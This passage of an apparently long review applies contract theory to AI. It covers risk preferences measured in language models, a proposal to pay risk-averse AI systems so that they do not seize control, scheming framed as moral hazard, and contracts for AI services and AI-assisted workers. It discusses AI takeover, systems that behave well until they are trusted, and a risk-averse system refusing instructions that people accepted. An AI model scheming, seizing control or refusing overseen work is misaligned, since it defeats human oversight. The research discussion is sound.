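| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models varied their caution with the recipient, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a human. The models also usually became more cautious when told that tokens would determine money, computing power or how strongly an AI would be steered towards helpfulness.

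The results for larger stakes are harder to reconcile with a constant r. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, with outcomes always 50% above or below it. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. Under exponential utility, these figures imply an r of 0.04 per dollar for the smallest gamble and about 0.00000013 for the largest, which is about 300,000 times lower. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for the smallest gamble but gave up about 8% to avoid the largest, so its neutrality over tokens didn't extend to large sums of money. A developer therefore can't measure r on small gambles and use it in the 1991 formula for large ones.

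In the paper's table, the certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens over repeated runs, compared with at most 0.034 for the other three frontier models. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes Claude Opus 5 as more stable than the others.

Two other papers found more risk aversion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated a positive and statistically significant coefficient for every model it tested, with Gemma 2 (9B) among the most risk-averse and Qwen 3 (14B) among the least. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found both of its models more risk-averse than the human participants they were meant to imitate. These results make it unsafe to assume that a language model has r = 0. They don't refute the trend towards neutrality, because the papers used different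 models and tasks.

All of these are choices between stated gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, and they warn that the answers may not predict what a model does as an agent. The answers also don't show how a system would respond to variance in its training reward, which it doesn't receive as money or tokens.

### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose deliberately giving AI systems a positive r. They worry that a future system whose goals differ from its developer's could try to seize control. They suggest paying such a system to cooperate and training it to have the same exponential utility over its wealth as the agent in the 1991 model.

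Let p be the system's estimate of its chance of a successful rebellion, and q its estimate of the chance that people will pay as promised. If failure leaves it with nothing and success with an enormous sum, it will cooperate for any payment above

(1/r) × ln[q/(q − p)].

With r = 0.01 per dollar, p = 0.50 and q = 0.51, the required payment is just over $393. Thornley and MacAskill put it at about $394, which is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day if the system discounts the future at 10% a year. If q is 0.9, $81 is enough. A risk-neutral system with p = 0.50 and q = 0.51 would require 98% of everything it could seize.

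This proposal restores the participation constraint, since the system is paid and can in effect refuse, but it reverses the effect of risk aversion. In the 1991 model, the contract is risky and refusing it is safe, so an agent with a higher r must be paid more to accept. Under this proposal, refusing is the risky choice, so a higher r lowers the payment needed.

However, if the developer ties pay to a noisy measure, it again has to compensate the agent for risk. At r = 0.01 per dollar, pay with a standard deviation of $100 carries a risk premium of $50. This is a reason to pay such a system mostly a flat wage. Thornley and MacAskill's basic offer is a wage for following instructions and not being caught doing anything suspicious. For work that people can't yet judge, such as research on making AI safe, they suggest audits, criticism by another AI, or delayed payment. An offer of $394 would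 have to rise to about $633 if payment came after five years.

Too much risk aversion also causes trouble, because a system with a very high r would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. It is less of a problem if r is too low. At r = 0.000001 the necessary payment is $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worthwhile for a very capable system.

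They discuss many objections, of which these seem the most serious:

- *Very powerful systems.* If p is at least as high as q, no payment is enough. The proposal can therefore protect people only from systems that trust the offer more than their own chances, and a patient system might accept payment until its chances improve.
- *Safety through control.* Cooperation may itself be a gamble if the system cares about the distant future, because small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. Taking over might then reduce the variance. Thornley and MacAskill argue that slightly higher pay outweighs this effect.
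- *Refusing useful work.* A system that cares about human welfare might disobey an instruction that slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if people judge the risk worth taking.
- *Generalisation.* Developers can train on small gambles, but protection depends on what the system does when the prize is control of the world.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested whether its risk aversion generalised to hypothetical situations with astronomical stakes. In those situations, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after the most effective methods. Despite this large increase, it still made risky choices far too often for the training to serve as a safeguard against rebellion.

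*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried describing a character instead of training on correct answers. The researchers wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the utility function at r = 0.01. They then trained a copy of the model without these statements, using a copy with the statements in its prompt as the teacher. The training situations were open-ended and excluded the format of the main test, which was menus of two options with numerical probabilities.

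Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models. The best versions of the two Qwen models took the risk-averse option 90% and 95% of the time on variations of the test, such as burying the choice in a longer task. The same models trained on worked answers did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

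One test question shows how extreme the target is. The first option gives an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second gives a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of the same loss. With r = 0.01 per dollar, the correct answer is the first option, which gives up about $660,000 on average to make the loss 8 percentage points less likely. Few people would want an assistant to manage their savings that way. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the system would be risk-averse only about its own resources, and that its pay could give it a reason to take sensible risks with other people's.

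### Does principal–agent theory bear on AI risk?

These proposals assume that principal–agent theory is useful for understanding dangerous AI systems. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, doubted that the existing models are much help. They were responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had criticised a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson read it as a claim that agency rents, the gains an agent makes beyond the minimum it would accept, would become enormous. He saw nothing like this in the economic literature.

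Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. In it, AI systems would slowly grow rich from these rents and later do harm by using their wealth to compete or fight with people. Principal–agent models estimate the rents but not what agents do with them.

Carlier and Davidson also considered a sudden accident, in which a system achieves its goal through a harmful action that its designers never thought of. Most models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write down a model in which the principal lacks this knowledge. For example, the principal might reward a system for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that one way of doing so would kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows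 so immediately.

They also saw more general problems. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Results also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, and most models assume that someone can enforce the contract.

Hanson replied that he had never called the literature strong evidence against the scenario. He had said that people who think AI is radically different from other agency problems should have to argue for that view. He said that any theory could be called brittle and limited, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions. He added that if ignorance of the agent's options matters in real life, modelling it would be a contribution. Carlier and Davidson answered that they expected new models to be useful for estimating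 rents, and that their doubts were about what the existing models could show.

The multitask model's prediction that noise weakens incentives fails when the agent can't refuse the contract, which is the kind of brittleness Carlier and Davidson had in mind. Its prediction that agents neglect unrewarded work still holds. Carlier and Davidson also thought that the models would change little if AI systems weren't paid, because computing power could replace wages. That is true only if the system can refuse the offer, because otherwise the principal doesn't have to compensate it for bearing risk, whether with money or computing power.

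On enforcement, they argued that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't hold them to their contracts. One commenter objected that people might keep using them if the losses seemed small compared with the benefits. Another pointed out that the "contract" is usually a metaphor for the motives that developers build into a system, and a system doesn't need a court to make it act on its own motives. Thornley and MacAskill's payments are different because the system has to trust people to keep their word.

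The writer Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents, since competing agents would bid them away. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim from "will" to "could". In the 1991 model, the agent earns no rent even without competition, because the principal lowers β until the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Rents appear when limited liability prevents her from lowering β that far, as with the worker who needed a bonus of 2.5 and earned a rent of 1. How much an AI system could gain from being hard to monitor therefore depends partly on whether it has anything a principal could take away.

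## Contracts for work done by AI agents

A firm that sells an AI system's work can refuse a contract, whereas a trained system can't refuse its reward function. The firm pays for the computing and keeps what it earns above that cost. Software instructed to run language models at a profit on a firm's behalf is in a similar position. Models that treat the firm or the software as the agent include a participation constraint, which models of training lack, so they are closer to ordinary contract theory. But they nearly always assume that the agent is risk-neutral, and most let the principal base payment on only one score.

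### Charging by the token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most sellers charge either by the token or by subscription. Suppose a seller charges p per token for an answer of x tokens, and the model costs the seller c per token to run. The seller earns (p − c)x, regardless of the answer's quality. In the terms of the 1991 model, the contract pays for length but not for quality, so the seller gains by writing longer answers and by using a cheaper model than the customer ordered.

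*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a healthcare provider that wants the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. The seller could send some of the notes to a cheaper model, and the provider would probably blame any poor summaries on the randomness of generated text. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such substitution hard to detect from the answers alone. It adds that customers can see the bill but not the tokens they are charged for.

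A subscription gives the provider the opposite incentive, to use too few tokens, because revenue is fixed and every token adds to costs. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to letting the model determine how long to think and setting its default effort at a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret these changes as raising the provider's profit at users' expense. That interpretation fits a subscription, but a provider that charges by the token would lose revenue by producing fewer tokens. The changes also made responses faster, so they are only weak evidence of a profit motive.

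Sellers could charge for results instead. Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also cite, suggests paying a recruitment agent one amount for each candidate it successfully screens and another for each hire. This arrangement sets a separate rate for each of two measures, so it is closer to the 1991 contract than most of the formal models are.

### A hidden choice of model and budget

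Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that makes two choices its customer can't see: which language model to use, and how many tokens to spend on a question. The customer sees only the accuracy of the answers, q, and values each percentage point at one unit of money. For a given model, accuracy depends on the token budget x:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k measures how quickly accuracy approaches M. The agent receives a share α of q and pays c per token. Both parties are risk neutral, and the basic contract has no fixed payment.

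The first token adds Mk to accuracy, of which the agent gets αMk. It therefore does no work unless α is above the activation threshold,

τ = c/(Mk).

Above this threshold, the agent adds tokens until its share of the gain from one more token equals that token's cost. It stops at x = ln(α/τ)/k, where accuracy is M(1 − τ/α). The principal keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). Raising α increases accuracy but leaves her a smaller fraction of the gain, and for a given model she keeps the most by setting α = √τ.

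If the better model also has the lower τ, the agent always prefers it. Otherwise, the agent uses the model with the lower τ when the agent's share of the result is small, and switches to the better model only if that share becomes large enough, because a higher ceiling is worth more to an agent that keeps more of the result.

Suppose the cheap model has M = 50 and τ = 0.04, and the better one has M = 90 and τ = 0.16. The agent's profit from a model is M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)], so the two models are equally profitable for the agent when its share α is about 0.70.

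| Share α | Model the agent uses | Accuracy | Agent's profit | Principal's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Cheap | 40.0 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.40 | Cheap | 45.0 | 13.4 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| 0.70 | Better | 69.4 | 27.3 | 20.8 | 48.2 |
| 1.00 | Better | 75.6 | 49.2 | 0 | 49.2 |

The principal would like to offer a share of 0.40, the square root of the better model's τ, and have the agent use that model. She would then keep 32.4. But at that share the agent earns 13.4 with the cheap model and only 8.4 with the better one. She would have to offer 0.70 to make it switch, which would leave her about 21, so she offers 0.20 and accepts the cheap model. A single owner who paid for the computing and kept the results would choose the better model, because it yields a surplus of about 49, compared with 42 for the cheap one.

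The agent makes two hidden choices, but both affect the same score, so it has no unpaid task to neglect. This is therefore not a multitask problem in the sense of the 1991 model.

#### Fees and risk

Sreenivas and Larson also consider a fixed payment. If the principal can charge a fee, she should give the agent the full share, α = 1, and charge 49.2 for the job. This is the rental arrangement again, and it eliminates the loss. Limited liability rules out the fee, and the best fixed payment is then zero. The principal's difficulty in this example therefore comes from limited liability, whereas in the 1991 model it came from risk aversion.

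Sreenivas and Larson don't include a risk premium, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the score has noise with variance σ², whichever model the agent uses. If the principal can charge a fee, risk aversion lowers the best share below 1, and in the example she goes back to the cheap model once rσ² exceeds about 45. If she can't charge a fee, moderate risk aversion changes nothing, because at a share of 0.20 the agent's profit of 4.8 covers the risk premium of 0.02rσ² until rσ² reaches about 240.

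### Calibration and simulations

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their accuracy curve to six small open-weight models from three families, using 2,962 mathematics problems from MATH and the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The curves fit closely, with R² of at least 0.983, once they include a "burn-in", a minimum number of tokens below which accuracy is zero. On MATH, the burn-in ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model to about 1,000 for the two DeepSeek reasoning models. The burn-in adds a fixed cost to each model, which usually makes the agent switch later.

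The fitted curves support a narrower claim than the theory's. Each model answered each question once, and accuracy at a budget of x is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly within x tokens. A larger budget therefore lets more answers finish, but the data don't show whether thinking for longer would have improved any particular answer.

The simulated agent used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and earned that share of the accuracy on 16 questions. The table gives the share at which it should switch to the better model and the share at which it learned to do so.

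| Pair of models | Questions | Cost ratio per token | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MATH | 4.0 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 1.5 | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MATH | 1.2 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 4.0 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | MMLU-Pro | 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 1.2 | 0.339 | 0.286 |

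Sreenivas and Larson also paired models from different families. In all ten pairings with a predicted switch, the learned share was within 16% of the prediction. In the other four, where one model should always win, the agent always chose that model.

These results show that a simple learner can find the best response, but they don't show that real sellers face such a switch. Sreenivas and Larson chose the cost ratios, usually so that a switch would occur. They also gave the learner the mathematical form of its profit, although a version without this help showed similar trends after more rounds. A simulated principal then spent 3,000 rounds learning which share to offer and ended close to the theoretical optimum. It faced an agent that had finished learning, so the two never had to adapt to each other.

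With the fitted values for the two Llama models on MATH, the principal should pay for the better model, unlike in the example above. She keeps about 45 at the share where the agent is predicted to switch to the better model, compared with about 37 at the best share for the smaller one. So whether she should accept the cheaper model depends on how much accuracy the better one adds for its cost.

Replacing the bandit algorithm with a language model gave less regular results. Sreenivas and Larson told three larger models to maximise profit and showed them their last 20 decisions. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, but spent too few tokens to maximise profit.

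### Paying for a good score

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen had earlier proposed a contract for a seller whose only hidden choice is which model to use. The customer scores each answer automatically and pays according to the score. The seller is risk neutral and payments can't be negative, as in Sreenivas and Larson's model. But the customer insists on the best model, doesn't know the seller's costs, and can set a separate payment for every score instead of a single share.

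With a pass-or-fail evaluation, the contract pays only for a pass. Suppose the best model passes with probability p₂ and costs c₂ per answer, and a cheaper one passes with probability p₁ and costs c₁. The seller uses the best model if the payment is at least

(c₂ − c₁)/(p₂ − p₁).

If the cost difference is one cent and the pass rates are 80% and 60%, the customer must pay 5 cents for a pass. If the pass rates are 40% and 10%, 3.3 cents is enough, although the task is harder. Saig and colleagues found this pattern with three Code Llama models, where the easier of two sets of programming problems required higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together.

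In the 1991 model, the incentive should be weaker when the measure is noisier. Here, an evaluation that barely distinguishes between the models requires a larger payment, because the seller is risk-neutral and the customer has ruled out accepting a cheaper model.

When the customer knows only an upper limit on the cost difference, the best contract pays a fixed sum multiplied by the outcome of a statistical test of whether the best model produced the answer. Not knowing the costs raised the payment by about 15% on both sets of programming problems.

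Saig and colleagues also used a conversation benchmark on which GPT-4 scored three Llama 2 models from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest expected pay averaged $4.19 per million tokens. It paid only for the highest scores, so pay had a standard deviation of $5.20, which they note may deter risk-averse agents. The contract with the least variance averaged $4.73, with a standard deviation of $1.71. If the customer had to cover the seller's risk premium, this second contract would be cheaper at any r above about 0.045 per dollar. It also had the lowest maximum payment, which rose from $6.16 to $6.63 when the customer didn't know the costs, an increase of 7.6% that the paper reports as 1.7%.

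### Paying for a second evaluation

A reliable evaluation may cost more than it is worth. In an example from Saig and colleagues' 2026 paper, a good model costs the seller 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. The customer can't tell which model the seller used without an inspection that costs 1. Using the good model would create a surplus of 1, but the inspection would use it up, so the customer gains nothing whether or not she asks for the good model.

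Under an adaptive contract, the customer first checks a cheap signal and pays for a better one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment in which the customer wanted the seller to use GPT-4o over two cheaper OpenAI models. She could see the length of an answer for free, or pay to have a judge compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, she paid $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. She sent short answers to the judge and paid $0.47 if the verdict was favourable. She gained 14% more than under the best contract without this second step, which paid for length alone.

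The calculation assumes that the seller controls only the choice of model, and that each model produces long answers at a fixed rate. A seller that could also adjust length would have reason to shorten an answer whenever the short version had more than a 6.4% chance of a favourable verdict, since 6.4% of $0.47 is $0.03. Length would then be a precise measure, but one that is easy to fake.

Saig and colleagues next let the customer inspect at random. She can then promise an enormous payment for a good result and almost never inspect. No contract is best, because she can always bring her inspection costs closer to zero by raising the payment and inspecting less often. Mirrlees's argument is similar, but uses a large penalty instead of a large reward. A best contract exists again if either the customer cannot commit to a probability of inspection or an inspection is never allowed to raise the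 payment.

Risk aversion would also rule out contracts that offer an enormous prize with a tiny probability. To an agent with exponential utility and risk aversion r, a chance ε of winning any sum is worth less than −ln(1 − ε)/r. If r = 0.01 per dollar and the chance of inspection is one in a thousand, no prize is worth more than about 10 cents to the agent. Saig and colleagues consider strict risk aversion less suitable for sellers of AI services. That may be right for a large company, but without risk aversion they need a separate restriction to exclude such absurd contracts.

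### AI agents that delegate to other AI agents

The principal may itself be a program that divides a job among other programs. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal–agent theory applies to such systems if the subordinate agents have both information that the supervisor lacks and goals that conflict with the supervisor's.

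The first condition usually holds. Each subordinate has its own instructions, tools and documents, and an AI supervisor that tried to read everything would fill its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A human supervisor would run out of time. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology could make everything visible. They reply that a model's internal computations would still be hard to interpret, and that if monitoring required no resources there would be little reason to delegate.

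The second condition is more doubtful. Rauba and colleagues rely on tests in which language models deceived people or hid their abilities. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge similar tests. They expect this to change when agents act for different people and firms. Goals would then conflict even without scheming, for example over price when one agent acts for a seller and another for a buyer.

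Rauba and colleagues use the theory to classify scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. A system that already acts against its principal without being seen is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well until people trust it and give it more freedom is a case of adverse selection, in which the agent hides its type before the contract begins. They concede that "contract" is ill-defined for language models, and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment the contract begins.

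That fixes when the contract begins, but not what the principal pays. In a numerical example from Rauba and colleagues, a $100 bonus for a good find makes a gold miner work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to $1,433. The miner is risk neutral, his wage can't fall below zero, and the owner measures only what he finds. The bonus has no obvious equivalent for a subordinate program that has no use for money. Rauba and colleagues propose research on audits, reputation systems and tournaments, but they don't model any of these.

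Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen answer the objection that AI agents may not be rational by saying that developers train them to optimise an objective. But an agent trained on one objective won't necessarily pursue whatever payment a supervisor offers later. Their assumption that agents maximise money rests partly on identifying agents with the companies that provide them. This is reasonable where a company sets the agent's computing budget, but less so for several copies of a model within one firm.

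Even an agent that cares about pay may misjudge the results of its actions. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated agent false beliefs about its environment. The principal promised this agent more than it would have promised a well-informed one, but ended up paying less because the agent overestimated its chances.

### Sorting tasks by how easily someone can check them

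Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics that should influence how to delegate a task. Verifiability, or how hard and costly it is to check the result, is the closest to the multitask model. If checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof, the principal can give the task to an agent it has no reason to trust. Tasks that are hard to check, such as open-ended research, need either a trusted agent or expensive supervision.

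Holmström and Milgrom's grouping rule also separates well-measured tasks from badly measured ones, but the two agents in their model are identical, so it doesn't matter which agent gets which kind. Tomašev and colleagues match tasks to agents that differ in trustworthiness. This is closer to hiring managers who already care about the part of the job that the firm measures badly. Their paper has no formal model, risk premium or pay rates.

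The two approaches also differ when one trusted agent could do every task. Sorting tasks by verifiability allows that agent to take both kinds. Under the 1991 rule, a principal who pays the agent for each test its code passes should have another agent judge the design for a fixed fee, if the two tasks can be separated.

In Sreenivas and Larson's model, every token costs the agent money, so an agent on a fixed fee would spend none. A principal who hires a firm in this position for work that nobody can check therefore needs another reason to expect effort, such as the firm's wish to be hired again.

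## Workers who pass tasks to AI

The agent may also be a person who has an AI system do part of her job. An analyst can ask a language model to draft her reports and then read the drafts carefully, skim them or send them out unread. Her employer can count the reports but rarely sees how well she checked them.

### Cheap output and costly checking

Suppose the analyst divides her effort between producing reports and checking them. She has the cost function from the teaching example, with k = 0.5, and earns the best rate found there, 0.29 per report. If a unit of effort produces one report, she puts 1.05 units into production and 0.48 into checking. If the employer gives her an AI system that doubles the reports per unit of effort, that effort earns twice as much under the same contract, so production effort rises to 1.43 and checking falls to 0.29. At three and a half reports per unit of effort,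 she stops checking.

How far the employer should cut the rate depends on what each kind of effort is now worth. Suppose AI raises the value of a unit of checking from 1 to 3, but raises the value of a unit of production effort only from 1 to 1.5 because many of the extra reports contain errors. Each extra unit of production then displaces checking that is also worth 1.5, so the best rate is zero even if the employer counts reports exactly.

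Shin (2026), in *What Capital After Labor*, describes the 1991 result differently, saying that the optimal contract weights easily measured tasks "more heavily than their substantive importance warrants". That can be true of relative rates, since the better measured of two equally valuable tasks may earn the higher rate. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is that the contract should weaken the incentive on the measured task, sometimes to zero.

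Shin also models uncertainty about whether the person or the AI did the work, and concludes that judging people by output reduces the cost of this uncertainty, while judging them by hours increases it. The paper's illustrative formulas set this cost to zero when evaluation depends wholly on output, so they assume much of the conclusion. Shin accepts that the result holds only if output is measurable and hard to game.

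### Whether to delegate and how carefully to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes two choices. She delegates a task to AI with probability d, and she checks delegated work with effort s. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The chance of success is

(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w],

where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the chance that she detects an AI error. More checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns.

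Let L be her stake, the difference to her between success and failure. Doing the task herself costs C_w, checking costs C_v(s), and running the AI costs nothing. Compared with doing the task by hand, delegating it gains her

G(s) = C_w − L(p_w − p_a) + (1 − p_a)(Lp_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s).

The first two terms are the effort she saves and the success she gives up if she doesn't check. The other two are the net benefit of correcting errors and the cost of looking for them. Her payoff is a constant plus d·G(s), so she delegates everything if G is positive at the best level of checking, and nothing if it is negative.

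The table uses the default values from Huang and colleagues: p_w = 0.75, p_a = 0.65, L = 14, C_v(s) = s and φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2as), where a is the worker's skill at checking. The employer has a stake of 26 and bears 30% of the worker's costs. Gains are relative to working by hand.

| C_w | Skill a | Her choice | Success rate | Her gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | Works by hand | 75% | 0 | 0 |
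| 1 | 0.36 | Delegates, s = 0.76 | 74% | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Delegates, s = 0.79 | 81% | 0.85 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.10 | Delegates, no checking | 65% | 0.60 | −2.00 |

The worker in the first two rows switches from using no AI to using it for everything when her skill rises from 0.35 to 0.36. This makes her slightly less valuable to her employer, who loses more from each error than she does. Her delegation benefits the employer only once her skill exceeds about 0.39.

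A better AI system can do harm in the same way. With C_w = 1 and a = 0.1, the worker does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time, and she succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, she delegates without checking, and the success rate on the task falls to 70%.

The jump occurs because her payoff is linear in d. If one task is worth delegating, so are all the identical ones, just as an agent with interchangeable hours moved all of them to the better-paid task. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of d, she delegates only part of the work over some range, and the transition becomes smooth. The jump therefore depends on how the cost of delegating varies with d, and people whose tasks vary may change more gradually.

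Nobody in the basic model chooses a contract, but Huang and colleagues consider two changes an employer could make. One is to give the worker a larger stake in success. The worker in the last row would return to manual work if her stake rose above 20, though a risk-averse worker would want compensation for the extra risk. The other is to reward checking directly, which makes checked delegation more common. This requires the employer to observe checking, but the problem arises because the employer has no measure of it.

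Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with AI, a difference of two cases. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with AI. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not as a test of it.

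### Paying for accuracy when errors are rare

Paying only for correct answers may not avoid the problem, because when an AI draft is already right, the worker submits the same answer whether she checks it carefully or not at all. As the AI improves, the employer can infer less about her effort from her accuracy.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out what this does to pay. The AI errs with probability p, and a worker who exerts effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), at a cost of c(e). Her answers are correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If she is risk neutral and earns R for each correct answer, she chooses the effort at which

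R·p·q′(e) = c′(e).

Extra effort matters only when the AI has made an error, so R must grow in proportion to 1/p to keep her effort constant. With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, keeping effort at 0.8 requires these payments:

| AI error rate | Payment per correct answer | Expected pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.84 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 |

Her effort costs her only 0.32 per task in every row. Yin and colleagues credit Bastani and Cachon with describing this paradox in 2025, and extend it to every payment rule that depends only on which answers are correct and never pays less for more correct answers. Random spot checks don't help, because the AI usually gets those tasks right too.

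The general result is weaker, however. It shows that a risk-neutral worker's expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). As the error rate p falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p increases a hundredfold but log(1/p) only doubles. Pay must still rise without limit as p approaches zero, but the theorem doesn't show that a well-designed nonlinear rule would be as expensive as the linear one.

Both results assume that payments can't be negative. If they could be, then at an error rate of 1% the employer could deduct 79.52 from the pay for every task. The worker would then earn 0.48 for a correct answer and lose 79.52 for a wrong one. With two wrong answers per thousand tasks, her expected pay would just cover her effort. This is the rental arrangement again, and few employees could afford it or would accept the risk.

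Careful checking also becomes less valuable as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, effort of 0.8 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs the employer at least 80. The paradox therefore matters most where errors are rare but very expensive.

Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, consider a worker who can train an AI system to imitate her. Under limited liability, her bonus for a good result equals the cost of her effort divided by how much it raises the chance of success, the same rule that sets an AI seller's payment for a pass. Suppose her effort costs 1 and she and the AI together succeed 90% of the time. If the AI's success rate on its own rises from 50% to 80%, her bonus rises from 2.5 to 10, and her rent from 1.25 to 8. But the improvement also makes her easier to replace. At 80%, the employer will pay for her effort only if a good result is worth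 at least 90 more than a bad one.

The worker therefore has reasons both to train the system and not to. Wu and Sundararajan find that a strategic worker invests in training only if it improves the AI's performance on its own faster than it improves their performance together. Her rent falls if training only makes her work easier, and she loses her job if the AI becomes good enough to replace her.

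### Planting errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to make the AI wrong on purpose. In a small share h of tasks, the employer shows the worker an AI answer that it knows to be false, and pays a bonus b if she corrects it. If μ(b) is the value she places on the bonus, she chooses the effort at which

h·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e).

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the same example, if 5% of tasks contain planted errors, a bonus of 16 keeps a risk-neutral worker's effort at 0.8. Expected pay is 0.64 per task whatever the AI's error rate, and the employer also pays to prepare the planted tasks. In the multitask model's terms, the employer can now measure a task it previously couldn't.

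As with random inspections of AI sellers, risk aversion limits how far the employer can rely on rare, very large bonuses. If μ(b) = (1 − e^(−rb))/r, with r = 0.01, no bonus is worth more than 100 to the worker, so at least 0.8% of the tasks must contain planted errors.

The method also requires that workers can't recognise a planted error without checking the answer. Employers can plant errors by altering correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce unnatural mistakes. They can also reuse real AI errors that someone has already corrected, if they have enough of them. If the planted errors differ from the natural ones, workers may learn to look only for the planted kind. The measure would then have poor congruence with the checking the employer wants.

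Yin and colleagues tested a version of the scheme for data labelling, using a political survey and a set of protein data. For equally precise estimates, their method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the protein data. But no workers took part. The researchers assumed the effort and cost functions used above, so the savings are what the scheme would achieve if people behaved as the model assumes.

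### Rewarding the use of AI

Some employers track whether staff use AI at all. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month, so the company required 200 queries a month and threatened to fine employees who repeatedly fell short about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it.

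Many employees were using the assistant to fill a quota. Under the 200-query target, 12% of the assistant's users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use rose sharply near the end of the month, and 31% of queries were repeated, personal or off-task. In July the company lowered the target to 100, but some branches told their staff later than others, and 15 had still not done so by the end of the year. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of the lower target.

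| Outcome per employee per month | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.69 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.72, not significant |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

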